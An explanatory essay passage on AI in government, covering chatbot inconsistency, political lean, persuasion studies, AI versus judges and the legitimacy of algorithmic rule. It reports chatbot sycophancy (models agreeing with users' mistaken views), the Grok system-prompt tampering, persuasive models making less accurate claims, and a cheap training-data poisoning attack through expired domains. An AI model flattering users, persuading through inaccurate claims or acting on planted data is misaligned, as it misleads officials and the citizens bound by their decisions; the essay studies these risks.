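A chatbot can answer the same question differently even when the wording is the same. 김 (2026), in *이재명, '중수청장 국무회의 참석' 비난에 제미나이 답변으로 반박*, an article on HuffPost Korea, describes a reporter who twice asked Gemini a neutral question about how to view the chiefs' attendance at cabinet meetings in light of the Constitution and the Government Organization Act. The first answer gave the case for and the case against. The second, after a restart, strongly attacked attendance, comparing it to a "toxic clause" that would destroy the agency's political independence.

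Two runs prove that the answer can vary, but they are too few to show how often it does. It varies because chatbots usually pick each next fragment of a word at random from the likely candidates, so two answers can differ from the first sentence and reach opposite conclusions.

In April 2026, Lee had already complained to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, that the chatbot sometimes acted unprompted. Hassabis replied that models can go "in a slightly different direction" if the instructions are not precise, according to asiae.co.kr's *President Lee*.

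An official can easily guard against both problems by asking the question several times and also asking it from the opponent's side. But an official who already has a quotable answer has little reason to keep asking.

### Models that agree with their users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It differs from sensitivity to wording because a sycophantic model responds to what it can infer about the user. A minister who writes "I am planning to cut this programme, is that sensible?" has revealed that they would like the answer to be yes.

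Chatbots tend to agree with users partly because developers train them towards answers that people rate highly, and people like agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that human raters, and automated raters trained on human judgements, sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistaken view over a correct one.

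*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 participants discussed political topics with chatbots that either validated or challenged their views. Short conversations with the agreeable chatbots left people more extreme and more certain in their views, while conversations with the challenging ones had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbots, and tended to see them as unbiased and the challenging ones as biased.

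That last result is the worrying one for government. A leader whose staff hesitate to disagree might ask a chatbot for an outside view and mistake its agreement for independent confirmation. Sycophancy can thus affect policy without changing an official's mind, by removing a doubt that might have led to a second look and so making the decision harder to reverse.

Lim writes that models tend to agree unless the user pushes them to object, so the remedy is to ask for objections. One way is to ask, as the Swedish prime minister did, whether one should think the complete opposite.

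### First drafts and defaults

A draft affects a decision differently from an answer, because the official may not notice there was anything to decide. Someone who asks for an ordinance gets a draft with the fee, distance and deadline already filled in. To change one of them, a reader has to notice it, think of an alternative and defend the change to colleagues, while leaving it alone takes no effort. Kingsland's annual water fee became law this way.

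*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people were asked to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided. Others had an assistant, built on the early language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had set up the assistant to favour one side of the question.

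People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the unaided writers to argue that it is good for society. An assistant that criticised social media had about the same effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, participants' own stated opinions had also moved towards the assistant's side, though by less. Most had not noticed a slant. The assistant also strongly influenced what people wrote when they spent several minutes on the task, so haste does not fully explain the effect.

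The technology is several generations old and suggested only the next few words. A modern chatbot writes the whole document, so its effect on the text is probably larger. Its effect on the writer's opinions could be larger or smaller, because an official who wrote none of the document may feel no attachment to it. For legislation, the effect on the text matters more, because a clause binds people whether or not its sponsor came to believe in it.

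### Political lean

Models can also favour one side regardless of who is asking. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left, and on many questions Democrats and Republicans agreed about this. Instructing a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

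In a 2026 Washington Post test of five chatbots on 20 sensitive questions, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok gave mostly or largely progressive answers, while Gemini was the most neutral and usually included both positions, according to 서울신문's *AI 정치성향, 챗GPT ‘좌편향’…제미나이만 ‘중립’* (2026). Four months later, a Gemini chatbot gave Lee an answer that dismissed his critics' position as sophistry. A chatbot that is neutral on average can still give a one-sided answer to a particular question. A model's lean on American controversies is also weak evidence of how it will handle a Korean one.

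A company can quickly change its chatbot's political lean. Companies usually give a chatbot hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before it receives the user's question. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Users noticed this clumsy change at once, but a slight bias in how a model describes the costs of a tax would be much harder to spot.

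In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested how a chatbot's political slant affects people's opinions and budget choices. About 300 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, talked to a chatbot with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none. In one task, they formed opinions on obscure subjects such as multifamily zoning. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final allocation.

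The slanted chatbots shifted participants' opinions and budgets toward the chatbots' slant by a statistically significant amount, even when that slant ran against the participant's own party. People who knew more about AI shifted somewhat less, but the relationship was weak. The budget task is unusually close to real government work, and it includes a "before" measurement, which the Kingsland logs lack. However, it was a game with no consequences for real schools or voters.

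### How far can a conversation move someone?

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on AI persuasion. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models, most of which had instructions to persuade them. The researchers then compared how much the participants and a control group agreed with a political statement.

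A model's training and prompting affected its persuasiveness more than its size did. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the choice of prompt made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. The most persuasive configuration moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. It worked mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. A busy official would struggle to catch the errors, because checking twenty plausible claims takes much longer than reading them.

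People are harder to persuade about choices they already know well. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates before national elections. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

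Unlike ordinary assistants, the chatbots in both experiments were instructed to persuade. The results show what is possible if a developer, or someone who has tampered with a model, wants to influence its users. They don't measure how much an ordinary assistant would sway a legislator who asks about Medicaid.

### Would officials react in the same way?

All of these experiments recruited ordinary adults, so their results need adjusting somewhat before they apply to a parliament or a ministry. Politicians know more about politics than the average participant and often have a public position to defend. They also have advisers, party whips and opponents looking for mistakes. On subjects a politician is known for, a chatbot is likely to have less influence than it did in the experiments.

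Experience does not seem to protect politicians from poor judgement in general. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) gave standard decision tasks, without AI, to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared them with ordinary citizens. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors. They stuck more firmly to an option presented as the status quo, and the framing of a choice strongly affected how much risk they would take. A ready-made draft or a loaded question would exploit these weaknesses.

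Most legislative work also concerns matters on which members have no settled view. The obscure topics in Fisher's experiment are more like a minor amendment to a defence bill than like abortion. The person consulting the chatbot is often a press aide or junior researcher, who may resemble the typical participant more than the member does. An experiment lasts minutes, while some officials consult a chatbot several times a day. Repeated use could increase the effect, or it could teach officials where the model goes wrong.

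These effects probably go in the same direction for officials, but their size does not carry over, so the 16 points can't be used to forecast how many votes would change.

### When many members ask one model

Members of an assembly can cancel out one another's mistakes, a protection that a single leader lacks. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the principle in 1785. Suppose that 101 members vote on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, and that each member is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. On average, about 61 will vote correctly. The majority is wrong only if at least 51 members err, so it is right about 98 percent of the time.

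Now let 20 of the members ask the same chatbot and vote as it advises. The chatbot is right 80 percent of the time, so every one of them has become a better judge. When it is right, the assembly needs only 31 correct votes from the other 81 members and is almost certain to get them. When it is wrong, all 20 votes go the wrong way and the assembly needs 51 correct votes from the 81, which happens about one time in three. Overall:

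chance of a correct majority = 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.33 ≈ 0.87

If 40 members follow the chatbot and it is wrong, 51 of the other 61 must vote correctly for the assembly to get the right answer, which practically never happens. So the assembly is right 80 percent of the time, the same as the chatbot, and the other 61 members add almost nothing to its accuracy.

| How the 101 members decide | Chance that the majority is right |
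|---|---|
| All judge independently | 98% |
| 20 follow one model | 87% |
| 40 follow one model | 80% |
| 20 follow two models, 10 each, with independent errors | 96% |
| 20 follow 20 separate advisers, each right 80% of the time | more than 99% |

The assembly does worse because 20 members share one adviser, so when it is wrong, all 20 vote the wrong way together. As the last row shows, 20 separate advisers of the same quality would make the assembly more accurate. A single model with 20 followers would have to be right about 97 percent of the time to bring the assembly back to 98 percent. No individual member has a reason to worry about this, since each follower's own accuracy has risen from 60 to 80 percent.

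Using two models recovers most of the loss, but only if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that they often make the same ones. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The real figure for an assembly with two chatbots would therefore lie between 87 and 96 percent. Chatbots with different brand names can also run on similar models. Microsoft first built Copilot on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, so a member who consults both may be using nearly the same model twice.

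### Parties and conflicting values

The 98 percent figure is too high a starting point because real legislators' errors were never independent. Legislators read the same newspapers, hear from the same lobbyists and receive the same briefings. If a chatbot replaces a memo that a lobbyist used to send to 20 members, the assembly loses no independence and may gain a better source. The calculation also assumes that followers always obey the chatbot and that debate never exposes a bad answer. A sceptical member or a good speech in the chamber would reduce the damage.

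Party discipline can reverse the result. Suppose that 55 of the 101 members belong to one party and always vote as their leader decides. If the leader is right 60 percent of the time, so is the assembly, whatever the other 46 think. If the leader starts following the chatbot, that figure rises to 80 percent, but each decision then depends on a single conversation with the chatbot. In a disciplined parliament, whether the leader and the leader's staff use chatbots therefore matters more than how many members do.

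Many votes have no correct answer, so a chatbot's advice on them can't be scored for accuracy. Whether South Korea's chief investigator should sit with the Cabinet, for example, depends on how much weight one gives to democratic control versus independence. A chatbot that several members consult can still change the result of such a vote. If a bill has 55 members in favour and 46 against, and the same chatbot's lean persuades five supporters to switch, the bill fails by 50 votes to 51. Each of the five may be able to give respectable reasons for switching, but the unelected company that trained the model would have had more effect on the outcome than any member of the assembly.

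## Would AI systems make better public decisions than officials?

A company's model would probably give officials better advice than they get now on some decisions, which would make the company's influence over votes less troubling. Software can predict certain outcomes more accurately than judges do, and in experiments the newest language models have applied clear legal rules far more consistently. The case for AI is weaker when the right decision depends on unrecorded facts, and accuracy can't settle a dispute about what a policy should achieve.

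### Predicting who will return to court

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home, based largely on a prediction of whether they would miss court or commit a crime if released. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on past New York City cases to make this prediction, then simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. The study predates chatbots, but it is still the best-known evidence that software can make a public decision better than officials.

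The main difficulty was that nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. They might not have behaved like released defendants of the same age and criminal record, because the judge may have seen something missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo.

The researchers got around much of this problem by using the differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The court assigns cases roughly at random, so both judges see similar defendants. The researchers know what the lenient judge's 90 did after release. They use the algorithm to pick the ten with the highest predicted risk and count those ten as jailed. That leaves 80 released defendants, as many as the strict judge released. If fewer of them missed court or committed a crime than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose better than the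 strict judge.

This comparison can't include the ten people whom even the lenient judge jailed. The researchers had to assume how such defendants would have behaved if released, and they tried several assumptions. In the simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, but violent crime fell too. The algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

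*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the range of risk rather than concentrating on the riskiest defendants. Even a model trained only to imitate the judges reduced crime more than they did, presumably because it copied their usual reasoning without their lapses.

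The economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what judges want. According to the review, he estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Handing over to an algorithm only the decisions in which judges made such mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Whether handing over every decision was better depended on the policy preferences assumed.

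### A simpler tool did worse than the judge

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, points the other way. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on a defendant's age and criminal history. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the score's recommendation in each of 1,891 cases. The score never decided a case alone, so the researchers calculated upper and lower limits for how well it would have done.

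The score did worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble. In 20.7 percent of the cases the judge decided without seeing the score, the score recommended cash bail and the judge required none. The reverse happened in 9.4 percent. A language model also did worse than the judge, though newer models might do better. The results come from interim data.

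The two studies tested very different tools. The New York algorithm searched a large set of cases for complicated patterns, while the Wisconsin score adds up a few factors. The Wisconsin recommendation also depends on how much risk the county will tolerate, so some of its harshness may have come from cautious policy rather than bad prediction.

Most courts that use risk scores have the simpler kind. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six tools for pretrial decisions. In pairs of defendants where only one later got into trouble, these tools gave that defendant the higher score 64 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. An agency that wants to replace officials needs evidence about the product it is buying, because the 2018 results don't apply to it.

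### Like cases, different judges

Officials also disagree with one another. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of randomly assigned asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges, so the outcome for some applicants depends as much on the judge as on the facts.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and the independent researcher Shivam Saran tested whether language models would be more consistent than judges. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and which side precedent favored. Sympathy swayed the judges, but GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, as law students had done in the same experiment.

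War crimes appeals are rare, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated the test with a car accident. A passenger has suffered $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and similar harm. Nebraska law would award her the full amount, while Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, and the judge must choose which law applies. A Wyoming court must follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court follows a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The designers of the original experiment took this to mean the state where both parties lived at the time.

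GPT-5 decided eight versions of the case 25 times each and followed the law every time. The 61 federal judges who took the original test followed it about half the time.

| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

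Judges probably do better in court than their score suggests, since they had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult. Some of their supposed errors may also have been lawful. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard allows only one answer. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there, which is a reasonable way to read "most significant relationship".

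Judges don't have that excuse under Wyoming's fixed rule. When the rule required the cap and the plaintiff was the more sympathetic party, only about a third of the judges applied it. Only about eight judges saw each version, so the exact fraction means little, but across the whole experiment the law required the cap in 46 percent of cases and the judges applied it in 31 percent.

### Is following the rules the same as judging well?

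Posner and Saran suggest that some judges avoided the cap because they thought it unjust to leave a badly injured woman with a third of her damages. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps, and Kansas's did so in 2019, after the judges had taken the test. A court staffed by GPT-5 would have applied the cap in every case until then. When many judges try hard to avoid a rule, their reluctance can be evidence that the rule is bad, and a system that always applies the rules would not produce that evidence.

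In an April 2026 lecture, described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner noted that law students, like AI models, apply the law rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He thinks models are rigid because they learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, which leaves out much of what influences judges. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) edited a summary of the first experiment that Claude had drafted. The summary suggested using AI where strict rules are desirable and emotion might cloud judgement, but the two researchers added that they doubted there were many such cases.

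The worry about rigidity is weak even in court, because an injured passenger's compensation should not depend on whether her judge dislikes caps. A judge who thinks a cap is unjust can apply it, say in the opinion that it is unjust, and leave the change to a higher court or the legislature. The worry is weaker still outside the courts. A housing caseworker, unlike a federal judge, has no role in developing the law, and few people would want one to ignore the income limit for tenants who seem likeable. Routine benefit claims require something close to the law students' approach.

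Consistency is also less of an advantage than it looks, because models that are each consistent can still disagree with one another. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked several models whether to break a contract when paying compensation would cost less than keeping the promise. On identical cases, one model recommended breaking the contract 3.9 percent of the time and another always did. Telling the models to act as an attorney made some more likely to recommend it and others less likely. A government that switched to another supplier's model could therefore change the outcome of thousands of cases without changing the law.

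*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) treats closeness to the judges' average sentence as a sign of accuracy. Every model's sentences were closer to that average than the judges' own sentences were. This is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy, because if judges are too harsh on average, a model that always matches the average will be too harsh every time.

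### Speed, cost and bribes

Slow government also does harm. A tenant who qualifies for help may lose the flat while waiting for it. Making general rules can be slow too. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) notes that the US government took three years to change one number in its air-quality standard for fine particles. It had to process 700,000 public comments, and it explained the change in a 200-page preamble, although the law asks for a "concise" statement. Caputo argues that agencies could use AI to work through claims and comments, while courts and the public use it to examine the results. Federal agencies have already reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact".

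AI would save less time than these figures suggest. Officials spent part of the three years weighing objections and preparing for lawsuits, and AI also makes objections easier to write, so the next rule might attract several million of them. Time saved in drafting can also be wasted. ChatGPT drafted Kingsland's data centre rules in under a minute, but the city later had to rescind them. The savings are more dependable in high-volume work such as benefit claims, where much of the delay comes from claims waiting for a caseworker.

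A less common argument for AI systems is that they are harder to bribe. A model has no debts or relatives and no use for cash, which is roughly why Albania's government gave an AI system called Diella a role in public contracts in 2025. This should reduce petty corruption, such as a caseworker demanding a bribe before approving a permit. But people can still bribe whoever writes the criteria for a tender, enters the data or controls the system's hidden instructions. Bribing the person who configures the system could corrupt every permit decision rather than a single one.

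Outsiders can also tamper with what a model learns. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* describes an event where a speaker cited research by Google computer scientists. They found that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data for as little as $60 by buying expired web domains. Such an attack would be hard to aim at a particular contract, so a corrupt insider is the more practical danger. But if the agency keeps a copy of the system and its instructions, auditors can rerun the same bids and see whether the winner changes, which they could never do with an official.

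### The comparison with real lawmaking

The fair comparison for an AI-drafted clause is with one written by a lobbyist or a junior aide, because elected members think through and write few laws themselves. Critics often compare AI drafts with laws of that rarer kind. Legal experts quoted in NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) explained that legislators often leave the drafting to staff, and that lobbyists and interest groups frequently supply text that members adopt with few or no changes. Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, said that AI might reduce mistakes and prejudice in lawmaking, because people "have their own frailties, biases, limitations".

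Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders write on Schneier on Security that they may prefer a legislator who turns principles into legal text with an AI tool to one who does it with lobbyists, provided the tool is trustworthy and under the legislator's exclusive control. Commercial chatbots don't meet the second condition, because a company trains them and can change them overnight. An aide also knows a lobbyist's interest and can read the draft with suspicion, but a chatbot's bias is harder to see. Lobbyists can also use chatbots to produce more drafts.

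Coglianese also warned that legislators who rely too much on AI may stop thinking problems through and "start to abdicate". So whether AI improves lawmaking depends on what it replaces. A small office that has always copied an industry association's bills may gain a second source and a way to find the loopholes in those bills. But if a legislator used to spend a week working out who should pay a fee, and now accepts the answer in an AI draft, the law has probably got worse.

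### Errors that better models may not remove

The most familiar objection is that AI systems invent facts, and lawyers still file documents that cite nonexistent cases. But Posner and Saran found no sign of invented law in GPT-5's decisions, probably in part because they had given it all the relevant cases and statutes. An agency can do the same and use ordinary software to check that every cited document is real. Errors and gaps in the case file are harder to guard against. GPT-5 received facts that a judge had already settled, while a caseworker first has to establish them, for example by finding out whether a lodger pays rent.

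Bias learned from past decisions will not disappear as models improve, because it comes from the records. Rearrest figures depend partly on where police patrol, so a model that predicts rearrest perfectly would still reproduce the patrol pattern. The New York study had less of this problem because courts record missed hearings themselves. Bias is also easier to measure in software than in a judge.

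Measuring bias does not settle what would be fair, because standards of fairness can conflict. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool catches 80 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 80 percent of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. It flags 50 people in the first group, including 10 of the 50 who would not have reoffended (20 percent). It flags 20 people in the second group, including 4 of the 80 who would not have reoffended (5 percent). The tool's flags are equally reliable for both groups, but people who would not have reoffended are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged if they belong to the first. The same arithmetic applies to human judges, and no improvement short of perfect prediction removes the conflict while the groups reoffend at different rates.

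Risk scores handle unusual cases poorly because they use only the information entered in a form. Judges can notice remorse, though a defendant's manner or their own tiredness can also mislead them. Language models narrow this gap because they can read a tenant's letter, but it is less clear that they will give it enough weight. When Posner and Saran told the older GPT-4o to consider sympathy, its response mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. A hardship rule makes such facts relevant, so a model that follows the law closely might apply it well, but their experiments did not test such a rule.

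A capable system can also pursue the wrong goal efficiently. Schneier and Sanders describe a Medicare programme that pays companies for using AI to reject requests for "wasteful" treatment. Critics call the scheme a bounty on denying care, and rejections are easier to count than the health of patients who went without treatment is to measure. Schneier and Sanders point out that the government could have used the same technology to approve necessary treatment faster. Officials pursue bad targets too, but some of them stall or complain to a reporter, whereas software won't object unless someone designs it to.

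The last danger is that one error repeats in every case. GPT-4.1 and the federal judges had almost the same score in the car accident test, 50 and 52 percent, but their errors followed very different patterns. GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where the two people lived, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming one. A Wyoming plaintiff had a fair chance of a correct ruling from the human judges, and a losing party could point to other judges who had decided otherwise. GPT-4.1's rulings would have shown no such disagreement to alert anyone. A uniform error is much easier to repair once found, because one correction fixes every future case. An agency that uses one model for everything therefore needs to check samples of its decisions against an independent source, such as a different model or a panel of experienced staff.

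### Which decisions could AI improve?

The case for AI is strongest where the right answer can be checked, such as whether an applicant's income is below a limit or whether a prediction came true. An agency can run the system alongside its staff for some months, without acting on the system's results, and compare their errors. If the system makes fewer errors and appeals work, keeping the old process also harms people, including those held in jail who would have returned to court. Rambachan's result suggests starting with the cases that officials predictably get wrong.

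Discretionary decisions are harder to test because more than one may be lawful. An agency can still measure whether similar tenants get similar answers and how often appeals succeed. AI could help by showing a caseworker how colleagues decided comparable hardship claims. None of the experiments shows that a model would use discretion better than an experienced official. If the model treated every claim alike, giving it that discretion would also remove much of the reason for allowing discretion.

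When people disagree about values, they can't say which decision is "better" until someone chooses the aim. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation of sentencing in Virginia in which judges always followed an algorithm's advice to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Sentences became shorter and fewer people went to prison, but reoffending rose slightly. AI can estimate the size of that trade-off, perhaps more accurately than any official. Whether to accept it depends on how much extra crime one would tolerate to imprison fewer people, and making the model more accurate would not settle that. Some people would object to AI making that choice even if they liked the result, because they believe it has no right to decide.

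## Would it be legitimate even if the decisions were better?

Making better decisions would not by itself give an AI system legitimacy, which is the right to decide for others. Philosophers say a wise AI ruler could still lack authority over the people it rules, procedures they can follow, an explanation of how it uses its power, and an open choice between competing values. Voters could supply some of these, most easily for narrow tasks such as deciding benefit claims.

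### From knowing best to being in charge

Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a political philosophy blog, sets out the usual argument for rule by experts in three steps. Adapted to AI, it runs:

1. Some political decisions are better than others.
2. An AI system knows better than citizens or officials which ones those are.
3. Whoever knows better should have authority over those who know less.

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which ones are better. He denies that this knowledge gives them the right to rule, and calls that inference the "expert/boss fallacy": "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) writes that a doctor knows more about illness than a patient does, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most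 people never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. Knowledge is a poor one, because people disagree about who has it. For example, even if one religion were true, few people outside it would think its followers were entitled to rule everyone else.

Estlund requires a justification for political power to be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, which exclude crazy and vicious views but include many mistaken ones. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he applies this standard to giving educated voters more power. Researchers can correct for the biases they know about, such as those of race and class, but education might be correlated with others that nobody has noticed yet. A citizen could reasonably worry about this. The same worry applies to a model that has passed every available test for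 bias.

In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan replied that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He also found Estlund's test close to a circular defence of democracy. This charge has some force, because democracy passes by definition if only views that favour political equality count as qualified, and it may fail if the test also admits people who reasonably doubt that voters are competent. This is a problem for Estlund's defence of democracy, but it does not supply the missing reason for step 3.

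Estlund does think that knowledge matters, since otherwise a coin toss would be as good as an election. Using the jury trial as his model, he argues that a jailer must respect even a mistaken verdict, partly because trials tend to reach the right verdict and all reasonable people can see this. He also argues that a good jury system would have authority over people who had never agreed to it, because it would be wrong of them to refuse. A defender of AI could borrow this argument. If a benefits system made far fewer errors than caseworkers, and anyone could check its record, it might be wrong to refuse it authority over routine claims. The argument does not apply to how generous benefits should be, because counting errors cannot settle that.

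### Procedures that people cannot follow

The philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. Officials may still sign everything. The argument of Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, is short:

1. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both.
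3. That reliance therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each new item to any free shelf space, which is more efficient than grouping similar goods together. The workers know what the system is for, but they can't find anything without its directions. Danaher fears that, as governments adopt one useful system after another, public decisions will also come to depend on systems that people can't follow. He thinks citizens must be able to question the factors a program uses to pick out likely tax evaders, not just know that this is its purpose. That is difficult when the code is a trade secret, the program has learned its own rules, or many programs interact.

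Step 2 is true of only some systems. When software applies a fixed rule and reports that a tenant's income is over the limit, the tenant can follow the reasoning, perhaps more easily than they could follow a caseworker's judgement. Step 1 is very demanding, since few people can follow a modern tax code.

Danaher does not want to ban such systems. He thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedures, and he takes seriously the argument that software could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. But he doubts that anyone can keep the benefits without losing public understanding. People who review a complex system would need a small group of experts to explain it. Giving every citizen a personal AI assistant might not help much either. Danaher cites chess teams of a person and a computer, in which top players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the computer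 too often. Likewise, a citizen might do best simply to believe the assistant's explanation of the government's algorithm, and would then understand no more than before.

### The duty to explain

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) separates three questions about power: whether it serves good ends, whether its holders follow proper procedures, and whether they have the right to hold it. Good decisions are relevant only to the first. Lazar argues that the other two require reasonably competent citizens to be able to find out whether they are being governed properly, which is possible only if those in power can explain their decisions.

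Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 residents to penalise people for littering. A computer picks them at random, in secret, and keeps no record. The next day none of them can prove their authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them any. Undisclosed use of a chatbot has a similar defect. Kingsland's council authorised the text of the data centre ordinance by voting for it, but members who did not know that ChatGPT had been used could not have authorised its part in choosing the details.

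In Lazar's view, officials owe this explanation mainly to the whole political community. If an AI system correctly refuses a tenant's claim, the tenant may have no valid complaint about the result. But the agency acts on the authority of all citizens, so the others do have a valid complaint if they can't tell whether it had the right to decide claims this way. The agency doesn't have to explain every case to every person, and can often explain the system as a whole instead. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), which summarises Lazar's argument, this includes showing that the training data are suitable evidence and that the system reaches the right decisions for the right reasons. A chatbot's own account of its reasons is weak evidence of that because it can be misleading.

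### Value choices behind technical outputs

Suppose a ministry can afford only one of two programmes. One would help 1,000 families with children, and the other 1,300 single pensioners. An AI system designed to do the most good recommends the programme for families. To reach that result, it must count helping a family as worth more than 1.3 times as much as helping a pensioner, since with equal weights it would have recommended the programme for pensioners. Even if the household numbers are accurate, that weighting is a political judgement, and a minister who sees only the recommendation may not notice it.

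When an AI system recommends one aim over another, it relies on some ranking of them. If the recommendation looks like a technical finding, people may not realize there is a ranking to challenge, and whoever built the system has made a political choice without the authority to do so.

Lazar's example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that informs US decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial. Since standards of fairness can conflict, its maker has to favour one. Lazar points out that the company's chief executive could tell the engineers to favour another and so affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. Previously, nobody could have done that without going through legislatures or courts.

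Making the system easier to understand is only part of the remedy. A legislature could also debate the relative value, write it into law and leave the calculation to the software. This is harder with a chatbot, because there is no such number to publish and the chatbot may weigh families differently when the question is worded differently. Human experts also hide political choices in technical language, but they don't all hide the same choice, whereas offices that share a model might.

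### Courts, central banks and other experts

Citizens already obey institutions they don't understand. Few could check a central bank's forecasts or follow a judgment on patent law. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, argues that everyone in a complex society has a lifetime's experience of leaving important decisions to "a faceless machine". Even senior judges defer to agencies on technical questions. Caputo quotes US Supreme Court justice John Paul Stevens admitting in a case about emissions, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

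The strongest objection to Danaher's argument is that no modern government would be legitimate if legitimacy required citizens to understand all its procedures. Danaher answers that deferring to experts is a compromise people should escape if they can, and that AI may widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

The reply works less well against Estlund and Lazar. Central bankers' power rests on more than their knowledge of economics, since a legislature created the bank and can change its aims, and named people have to explain what it does. Even with these checks, expert power is disputed. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the leaders of expert agencies from removal by the president. Caputo reads the decision as an attempt to make it clearer who is responsible for what government does. If unclear responsibility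 is a problem in agencies run by people, it is a bigger one when a model makes the decisions and no named person answers for them.

### Authorising an AI by vote

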